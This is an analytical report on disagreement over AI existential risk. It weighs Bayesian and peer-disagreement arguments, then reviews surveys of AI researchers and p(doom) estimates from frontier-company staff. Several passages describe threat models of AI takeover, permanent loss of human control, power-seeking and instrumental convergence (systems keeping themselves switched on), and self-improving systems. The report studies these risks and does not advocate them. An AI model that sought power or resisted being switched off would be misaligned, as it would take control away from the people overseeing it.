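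People who argue about AI don't meet these conditions. They often know each other's headline figures, but the die example shows that this isn't enough. They would also need common knowledge that they both update by Bayes' rule. Anyone who suspects, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that a high p(doom) can be a signal of commitment will not treat it as an honest posterior. Aumann's proof also assumes that everything people learn is true and that they always know what they know. Two people with the same prior can go on disagreeing if such assumptions are relaxed in natural ways.

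Of the conditions in Aumann's theorem, the common prior matters most here. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exchange, the sceptics started from the slow pace of past change and the worried group from the fate of less intelligent species. The theorem doesn't apply to people with such different starting points. Theorems about opinions merging as evidence grows don't need identical priors, but they do need a great deal of shared evidence. If the sceptic and his colleague are honest, rational and fully aware of each other's views, and still disagree, Aumann's result implies that their priors differ. Whether rational people can have different priors in that situation is a separate question.

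### Where a prior comes from

The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that they could be only if they disagreed about how they came by their priors. Standard Bayesian models leave no room for this topic, because everyone in them knows everyone's prior from the outset. Hanson added an imaginary earlier stage at which a person doesn't yet know which priors they and other people will get. He called the person's credences at that stage their pre-prior. A person is "pre-rational" if their actual prior is what they would get by starting from the pre-prior and learning which priors everybody received:

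q_i(E | p_1, p_2, …, p_N) = p_i(E)

Here q_i is person i's pre-prior, E is any event, and p_1 to p_N are the priors of all N people, including person i. The left side depends on everybody's priors, but the right side depends only on i's own. Person i must therefore think that, given their own prior, other people's priors carry no further information about E.

This is a demanding condition. Suppose a fair coin toss had decided whether the worried colleague would be gloomy, with a prior of 30%, or cheerful, with a prior of 1%. To keep the 30% and be pre-rational, she has to believe that catastrophe is more probable in worlds where the coin made her gloomy. Her pre-prior would be 15.5%, halfway between the two, and she would have to think the gloomy result about 2.3 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. But a coin toss gives no information about AI, so her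 pre-prior should give the same probability of catastrophe whichever way the coin landed, and so should her prior. Hanson's argument doesn't determine whether that probability is 1%, 30% or something else.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If both are pre-rational, each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller universe was more likely, and that the other's prior tracks the truth only to the extent that it varies with their own. They can't explain their disagreement by genes for optimism, because the rules of inheritance are the same for both and have nothing to do with the size of the universe.

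Temperament is the source of AI priors that most resembles the coin. If the sceptic is cheerful about everything and his colleague has always expected the worst, neither trait is evidence of whether an AI system would seek power. Anyone who suspects their figure comes from temperament has a reason to discount it.

Professional training is harder to judge, because it supplies knowledge as well as habits. Hanson treats differences in knowledge as differences in evidence, so a machine-learning researcher who has watched many models fail can reach a different posterior without having a better prior. The habits must still be justified. An economist may expect gradual change, while a security engineer assumes that someone will eventually break into any system. Each habit has probably worked well in its own field, which is some reason to trust it there. But the two disagree partly about whether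 advanced AI is more like a growing economy or a network under attack.

Hanson also finds little reason to think that some children are better than others at choosing which adults to copy their priors from. Adults have more choice about their social circle. Someone who joined an AI safety group because they were already worried did not get the worry from the group. But someone who joined with no opinion and adopted their friends' p(doom) would have to explain why those friends were a better source than the ones they might have made elsewhere.

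In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a later blog post, Hanson reports that nearly everyone who hears the argument seems persuaded. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls it "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. Taken literally, pre-rationality seems too strict. If a modern reader had been born in the fifteenth century, they would probably have believed in witches. To be pre-rational, the reader would have to think that witches are more probable in worlds where they were born then, when the sensible conclusion is that their fifteenth-century self would have been wrong. Hanson has accepted that people are not pre-rational if they expect they would have had crazy beliefs had a crazy person programmed them. He explained that his main target was disagreement among people who all believe that none of them is crazy.

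Yudkowsky rejects the argument for a different reason. Every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so he thinks learning that a biased process shaped your prior is not enough reason to abandon it. Schoenfield defends a similar position with the example of a believer who learns that she would have been an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield thinks the believer should ask whether her upbringing probably made her irrational, as a mind-altering drug might. If it gave her one rational set of standards when another was available, she can keep her belief. Schoenfield rejects a tougher test, in which the believer sets her own reasoning aside and asks whether her belief is probably false. On a question where the evidence permits either answer, even a perfectly rational person who had thought it through alone would fail that test.

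Schoenfield accepts a drawback of this defence. If several sets of standards are rational, she writes, the people whose standards lead them to more truths "are just lucky". Hanson would not let anyone keep a prior if its accuracy would be just a matter of luck. Even if Schoenfield is right about what people may believe, the possibility that they are lucky gives others no reason to adopt their views. For example, telling a minister that estimates of 1% and 30% are both permissible does not help the minister choose between them.

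Schoenfield is also less lenient about beliefs that people acquire as adults. The philosopher G. A. Cohen realised that he accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language because he had studied at Oxford, and that he would have rejected it if he had studied at Harvard. Schoenfield thinks his kind of case is more worrying than the believer's, because a view acquired late may conflict with standards the person has used all their life. Most people formed their opinions about AI as adults, so their case is closer to Cohen's. Someone who would have had a different p(doom) at another employer should at least check that their estimate fits the way they reason about other dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war.

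### What to do when a peer disagrees

The sceptic also knows that an intelligent colleague has looked at the same evidence and reached 30%. Conciliationists think this should move him towards her figure. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defends a strong form of conciliation, the equal weight view, on which people should give a peer's judgement as much weight as their own. Kelly explains the view using simple averaging, which would move both of them to 15.5%.

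Elga supports the equal weight view with the example of a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider as good a judge as you are, watch a close finish and disagree about which horse won. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, the disagreement would give you some evidence that you are the better judge. After many such disagreements, you could become almost certain of this without ever checking a result. Elga thinks this is absurd, so you should be only 50% confident that you were right. David Christensen, another conciliationist, gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill and get different totals. They have often disagreed before, and each has been right about half the time, so it would be arrogant for either to insist on their own total.

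Applied everywhere, the equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question. Elga's answer depends on how he defines a peer. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers if they are equally familiar with the evidence and equal in general virtues such as intelligence and honesty. Elga counts someone as your peer if, before working through the question, you think that person would be as likely as you to be right if you disagreed. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann thinks Beth is clever and well informed but wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. She therefore doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to meet Beth halfway. If Ann tried to set aside all these related questions too, she would have no definite opinion left about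 Beth's judgement.

Many arguments about AI are like this. The sceptic and his colleague probably also disagree about whether intelligence brings power, whether companies will notice failures in time and which past cases AI resembles. They are peers by Kelly's definition, but perhaps not by Elga's. Elga still thinks people should defer more than they usually do, particularly when they agree on most of the surrounding questions. Someone at 20% and someone at 30% who accept the same account of how a takeover would happen should move towards each other. Conciliation therefore applies most strongly to people whose views are already close. Two camps could both follow Elga's advice and remain as far apart as before, with less disagreement within each.

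Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. In one of his cases, two people put a hypothesis at 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. Splitting the difference takes both to 0.5, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but two people have carelessly arrived at 0.7 and 0.9. When they meet, the equal weight view makes 0.8 the rational credence for both, although each has learned only that someone else made a similar mistake. This could easily happen among friends who all have a high p(doom), or all have a low one.

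On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, a person's credence should depend on all their evidence, including the fact that others read the original evidence differently. He thinks even someone who is right should take their peers' disagreement into account. For example, a mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less confident if one colleague after another independently examines it and declares it unsound.

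The total evidence view seems closer to the truth, because it would be strange if the quality of someone's reasons stopped mattering once they heard another opinion. On this view, a sceptic who can answer each step of Carlsmith's argument has a better claim to 1% than one who finds the conclusion far-fetched. The view helps less when two careful thinkers disagree, since each will believe they read the evidence correctly. Kelly also grants that a person who knows only the opinions of two equally informed people should give those opinions equal weight. Many members of the public are close to that situation on AI.

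*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, a conciliationist reply, calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but maintains that equal weight, or something near it, has to be correct. Conciliation also faces a problem when applied to itself. If Elga regards Kelly as a peer on the subject of disagreement, conciliation requires Elga to become less confident in conciliation. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concedes that fully conciliatory views can therefore give incoherent advice. He recommends conciliating on many other matters but not on how to handle disagreement.

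### Experts on an event with no precedent

When the other person knows more, splitting the difference may be too timid. Elga defers completely to his local weather forecaster, so that his credence in rain, given that hers is x, is also x:

P(rain | forecaster's credence in rain is x) = x

He thinks this kind of deference is rarely reasonable across the board. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain aubergines, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Schoenfield adds that deference makes sense only when the expert weighs evidence as you do. An atheist can accept that a priest knows far more about the Bible and still not defer to him on whether Jesus performed miracles. Similarly, a sceptic can accept that Hinton knows more about neural networks without adopting his p(doom), if the sceptic thinks the figure depends on a view about intelligence and power that experience with networks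 doesn't support.

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against the general habit of deferring to experts, which he calls modest epistemology. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he considered far too tight. He argued that the central bankers had little to gain personally from being right, and that several economists he trusted had explained the mistake in public. A modest person would instead have assumed that the bankers knew better than an amateur. When the bank later loosened its policy, the economy improved, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his judgement. He advises looking at experts' incentives before deciding whether to defer to their consensus.

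The example is weaker support for trusting one's own view of AI than it first appears. Yudkowsky was choosing between groups of experts, and he could later check his choice against how the economy performed. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, and one success doesn't show how often people who overrule official experts are right. Incentives also give reason to doubt both sides, since AI companies profit from confidence and safety organisations raise money from concern. Still, Yudkowsky is right that deference can't fully replace judgement, because people have to decide for themselves who the experts are.

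Kelly argues that someone's belief is evidence for what they believe to the extent that it reliably indicates the truth, just as the colour of litmus paper is evidence of an acid. If it rains on 80% of the days for which a forecaster predicts rain, we know how much weight to give her predictions. No one has a record like that for existential catastrophes. Kelly notes that evidence about reliability is much easier to get for weather forecasting than for metaphysics, and forecasting an AI catastrophe seems closer to metaphysics in this respect.

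Elga observes that someone can be a peer on arithmetic without being one on euthanasia, and the same applies to the separate parts of an argument about AI. A machine-learning researcher's view deserves weight on Carlsmith's third premise, which concerns how hard it is to build a system that doesn't seek power. The fifth premise, that a disaster would grow until humanity lost control, depends at least as much on how governments, armies and companies respond as on the technology, and specialists in those subjects may know little about AI. Estimating the final probability requires all of this knowledge, along with a prior for whatever the steps leave out, and no existing profession trains people to do that.

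## Surveys of published AI researchers

Published AI researchers have at least some of the knowledge needed to estimate existential risk from AI, and thousands of them have done so. Most gave their estimates in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the newest published figures are from October 2023.

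For that round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) wrote to about 20,000 people, trying to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML and had 738 respondents. A peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published under the same title in October 2025, covers both rounds and reports that researchers from the four added venues held similar opinions to the rest.

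### The 2023 answers

AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a question about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For that question they had to assume that such machines will exist, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

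| What respondents put a probability on | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Median and mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 5%, 15.7% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 10%, 20.5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly, for example in extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 5%, 14% |

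On the general question in the top row, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean, 16.2%, is more than three times the median, 5%, because a minority gave very high figures. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have the same median and mean as the 1,321 researchers. If the highest of those five answers were 100% instead, the mean would rise to 23% and the median would stay at 5%.

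Headlines of 5% and 16% could therefore both describe these answers accurately. Which average is more useful depends on how one thinks opinions should be combined, but neither is a consensus. Individual researchers also had mixed expectations. On the long-run question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

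The risk figures hardly moved between 2022 and 2023, although OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between and the researchers' other forecasts changed a lot. Their forecast for when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. The median for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Most of these researchers apparently did not think AI would be much more dangerous if it arrived sooner. Similarly, assuming that advanced AI will arrive raises Carlsmith's total only from 5% to 8%.

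### How the wording changes the answers

In both years, the probability in the second row of the table was higher than the one in the first. It should not be, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Each person saw only one version of the question, chosen at random, so nobody contradicted themselves, but chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the 2023 means less than once in a hundred surveys. Perhaps a catastrophe is easier to imagine when the question names a cause.

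The increase in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference in answers, because people tend to give round numbers. About 51% of those who saw the control question gave at least 10%, as did at least 41% on each of the other two questions. The median can double if a tenth of the respondents move from below 10% to 10% or more.

The long-run question had the opposite effect, with a mean of only 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes. That category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise the risk if it has any effect. Respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad futures, which probably left less for the worst one.

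Questions about timing produced even larger gaps. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, though an occupation seems to be no more than its tasks. For high-level machine intelligence, people who named the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters, and add that they know of no special forecasting skill among their respondents.

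Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. This complaint is fair for the long-run question, because people can easily leave out the condition when they quote the result. But the three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and their mean answers were higher.

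Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Answers to the question that named "inability to control" as the mechanism suggest that specifying one would not necessarily have lowered the estimates, but that mechanism is very general, and a detailed scenario might have had a different effect.

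AI Impacts replies that it tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and that it uses several wordings because answers depend on them. Half of the respondents had also considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. This answers the charge that one loaded question produced the 5%, but not Dietterich's other point, that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they type a number. AI Impacts more or less accepts that point, calling the figures rough estimates that are mainly useful for disproving the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

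All the wordings may also push people's estimates too high. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, some college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be attempts to express a tiny probability. It adds that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI, and have presumably come across other small risks, give similar or somewhat higher figures.

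The reply is convincing about what respondents meant. The experiment raises a separate worry, that many people have no settled credence until someone asks for one, and then form it from cues in the question. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the average graduate, so the effect on them may be much smaller, but nobody has tried the lightning version on them.

### The researchers who did not reply

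About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If people more worried about AI were more likely to respond, the survey's risk estimates would be too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left after seeing what the survey contained. Even if the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the later extinction question were all among the least worried, the medians would still be 5%.

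The people who never started the survey are a bigger problem, because nobody knows their opinions. On the long-run question, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance below 5%. If 52% of non-respondents would have done the same, which is not a large difference, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. A median of zero would require a larger difference, with more than half of non-respondents answering 0%, compared with at most 36% of respondents.

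The limited evidence on the direction of the bias is mixed. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with first degrees from Asia also replied less often, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email, and she criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the conferences on AI ethics.

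AI Impacts' best evidence against self-selection comes from asking respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was again 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote their view of it, so an influx of people already worried about AI can't explain the result.

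However, the same finding makes the 5% less impressive as expert opinion. If researchers who barely remember thinking about the question give the same median as the whole group, then for many of them the figure is closer to a prior than to a conclusion from their knowledge of AI. The figure reflects what technically trained people find plausible at first sight. That is useful evidence, particularly against the claim that the danger is absurd, but a thousand such answers carry less weight than a thousand separate investigations would.

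### What researchers worry about when nobody mentions extinction

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for any probabilities. They sent their survey in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to this question. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up categories, which the team refined and applied by hand. Some answers were placed in two or three categories.

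Existential risk was the main worry in 3.4% of the answers, and hype in 5.1%. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it.

The UCL survey has its own weaknesses. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, compared with 15% for the 2023 Expert Survey on the same basis. AI Impacts puts the UCL rate at 4%, counting only the responses in the final analysis. The UCL team also offered no payment, and acknowledges that people who like answering such questions may not be typical.

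The 3.4% also depends on how the team categorized answers. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, such as handing important decisions to AI systems that may not share our interests, and 1.0% concerned disempowerment. All three categories could count as existential catastrophe as this report uses the term, and together they make up at most 8.4% of answers, not far behind malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people were worried about control or alignment. She still thinks such fears are a small part of the picture, which seems right however the answers are counted.

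These results are compatible with the Expert Survey, though newspapers could present them as a refutation of it. Someone may think there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and a 95% chance that AI-generated lies will distort elections within a few years. When asked for their biggest worry, they might well name the lies. If every AI researcher ranked extinction second, the share naming it as their biggest worry would be zero.

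The Expert Survey shows the same pattern. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. The same pool of researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. A risk's low rank among researchers' concerns is therefore poor evidence that they give it a low probability, and the 5% median is poor evidence that they often worry about extinction.

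O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the Expert Survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and say that asking for probabilities hides the researchers' uncertainty and the diversity of their views. The first criticism is partly right, as the inconsistent forecasts show. The second applies more to how people quote the survey, because the answers spread from 0% to 70% and show most of the diversity, which is hidden when someone reduces them to a median.

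One of the UCL findings helps explain why researchers differ. The team asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, was inevitable, but did not define the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that it was and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. So part of the disagreement about danger may come from a disagreement about whether the dangerous systems will exist, which AI progress can settle.

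### Does knowing the arguments make researchers more worried?

The surveys so far weight every AI researcher's answer equally, whether or not the researcher has read anything about existential risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured how much respondents knew about the subject. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship in which Field took part.

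Many of the researchers surveyed did not know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the argument that AI systems might seek power. Fifty-eight percent were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

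Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Those familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

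Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. If so, low estimates from researchers who have never encountered the arguments deserve less weight. But it could equally be that people who are already worried choose to read about AI safety. People who can explain the theory of homeopathy probably trust it more than average, but that isn't a reason to think other people would trust it if they studied it. If worry leads to reading, the best-informed group would give high estimates even if the arguments were poor, because people who found the arguments unconvincing would have gone to work on something else.

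The small group of safety researchers makes the correlation harder to interpret. They chose a career in the subject, know its terms, and scored far lower than the others on whether catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.27 for academics). Because the correlation is so weak, they could account for much of it by themselves.

Field also ran a small experiment. He gave each respondent one of four short passages at random and compared their opinions before and after reading it. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings didn't clearly change them more than the article did. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, but it's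 weak because the passages took under five minutes to read and only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each passage. A much better test would be to follow students through a whole course on AI safety, with places given out by lottery.

About 77% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable for someone who puts the risk at 2% but often hears others put it at 50%.

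### Newer surveys with different questions

A much larger study from 2026 reports probabilities well above the Expert Survey's 5%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026) about 24 types of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. Assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The average estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for misaligned AI. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for misaligned AI fell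 to 9%.

These are not estimates of existential risk, because the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, judging by a comparison in Carlsmith's report. The definition also included harms that are hard to measure, such as the global collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that the thresholds may not be equally severe.

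They also point out that forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01–0.35% for 2030, but for events that kill around 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is at least sixty times higher. Some of that gap might reflect a real difference between the two groups, but no one can say how much, because the Delphi participants were considering much smaller events, on the scale of a very bad hurricane. The 24 probabilities also can't be added up to give a total, because an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one catastrophe might well set off another.

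*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported the most recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and the rest chose the current speed. Researchers may have become more cautious, but the 2023 question did not offer stopping as an answer, and it asked what would make them optimistic rather than what they would support.

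Even a real shift towards slowing down would not show how probable researchers think a catastrophe is. Some may want more time to deal with unemployment or misinformation. Others may be thinking about extinction, but with the gains and losses in the earlier example of the minister, a year's delay was worthwhile at any risk above 2%, so a researcher who put the risk at 3% would have voted for it, as would one who put it at 90%.

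## Estimates from frontier AI companies and AI safety institutes

Staff at frontier AI companies know the newest models better than most published researchers, and several have given figures well above the researchers' median of 5%. Their views reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

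Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, wrote that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings a few days earlier.

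Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Others thought Hubinger should not have given a number. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that journalists who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

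Gold is probably right about how people hear the number. As Axios observed, 10% can be shorthand inside a company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane. If Hubinger meant it as shorthand, his figure is closer to a prior than to a measurement. But the lack of a track record is just as much a reason to doubt very low figures, and Hubinger did say he was giving a personal view. If someone who helps to build a technology thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, keeping quiet would mislead people more than giving the figure.

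### What each person's figure refers to

The table lists well-known estimates from company staff and other prominent researchers, and recent statements by two people that contain no number. Hinton and LeCun no longer work for a frontier AI company. LeCun's figure comes second-hand from JLW Newsletter (2026), so its exact wording and date are uncertain.

| Person | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | Date |
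|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated | 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes over, or human extinction (reports differ) | none stated | none stated | 2024 onwards |
| Paul Christiano | 22% | AI takeover | none stated | none stated | 2023 |
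| Paul Christiano | 46% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | ten years after powerful AI | powerful AI exists | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | no number | permanent loss of control | none stated | superintelligence without more robust alignment | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | below 0.01% | "doom" | none stated | none stated | quoted in 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AI Security Institute | no number | loss of control | none stated | none stated | March and June 2026 |

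No two of these figures cover the same event and horizon, so ranking or averaging the eight rows would not be meaningful. Some comparisons are still possible. Human extinction within ten years would count as doom on any ordinary definition, so the probability LeCun gives it must also be below 0.01%. His estimate and Hubinger's therefore differ by a factor of at least a thousand, and better definitions could only widen the gap.

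Reports disagree about what Hinton's 10–20% estimate refers to. Axios gives it as the chance of human extinction, while JLW Newsletter quotes him telling the BBC that it was the chance of AI "taking over". In June 2024, Hinton gave estimates of 50% and around 15% at the same time, the lower one after allowing for other people's views. The difference therefore needn't reflect any news about AI, although the newsletter interprets it as a fall showing that Hinton thinks the field is responding to warnings.

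To compare a takeover figure with an extinction figure, we need to know how likely a takeover would be to kill everyone. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, said in 2026 that he saw about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agrees with his colleague Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a one in four chance of causing human extinction, counting extinctions up to 300 years later. Together these give about a 9% chance that AI takes over within ten years and humanity goes extinct as a result. Someone who accepted Greenblatt's one in four and Hubinger's 10% would have to put the chance of takeover within the decade at over 40%, unless they expected AI to kill everyone in some other way.

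Hubinger's figure also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence soon. Gaydio reported that he said the risk from present models is low and that he was worried about AI systems building smarter versions of themselves. If almost all of the risk comes from superintelligence, and he thinks it has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, his estimate implies at least a 17% chance of extinction once it arrives. If he puts the chance of its arrival at 30%, the implied risk is at least 33%.

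People who doubt that superintelligence will arrive so soon can reject his total without disputing anything he believes about alignment. One of them, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, accepts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that AI systems have solved hard problems and improved parts of their own machinery, but he thinks this is very different from self-sustaining improvement. He points out that chemists have made many components of a cell but have never assembled a living one from scratch. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that the parts will add up. But a half-finished cell does nothing, while AI development already works as a loop with people in it, so AI could speed up a great deal before anyone removed the people.

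Christiano's statement from September 2026 is hard to compare with his 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of takeover because it is conditional. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. "Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but he didn't say how likely the condition is, so he may not have become more pessimistic. For example, a 44% chance of the condition and a 50% chance of losing control if it holds would still give 22%, ignoring other routes to takeover.

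Estimates also vary a lot among staff at the same company. Published lists attribute an estimate of 0–10% to Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and one of over 80% to Paul Crowley, a computer scientist there. Coxon's claim that AI developers believe AI *could* kill everyone is true of both, since someone who puts the risk at 2% believes it could happen.

### Official positions

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were speaking for themselves, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded when PBS asked for comment. Amodei's 25% is also a personal estimate, although people will associate it with the company he runs.

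The companies have come closest to a shared position by endorsing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. By August, 1,224 people had signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI had formally endorsed the statement, according to *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026).

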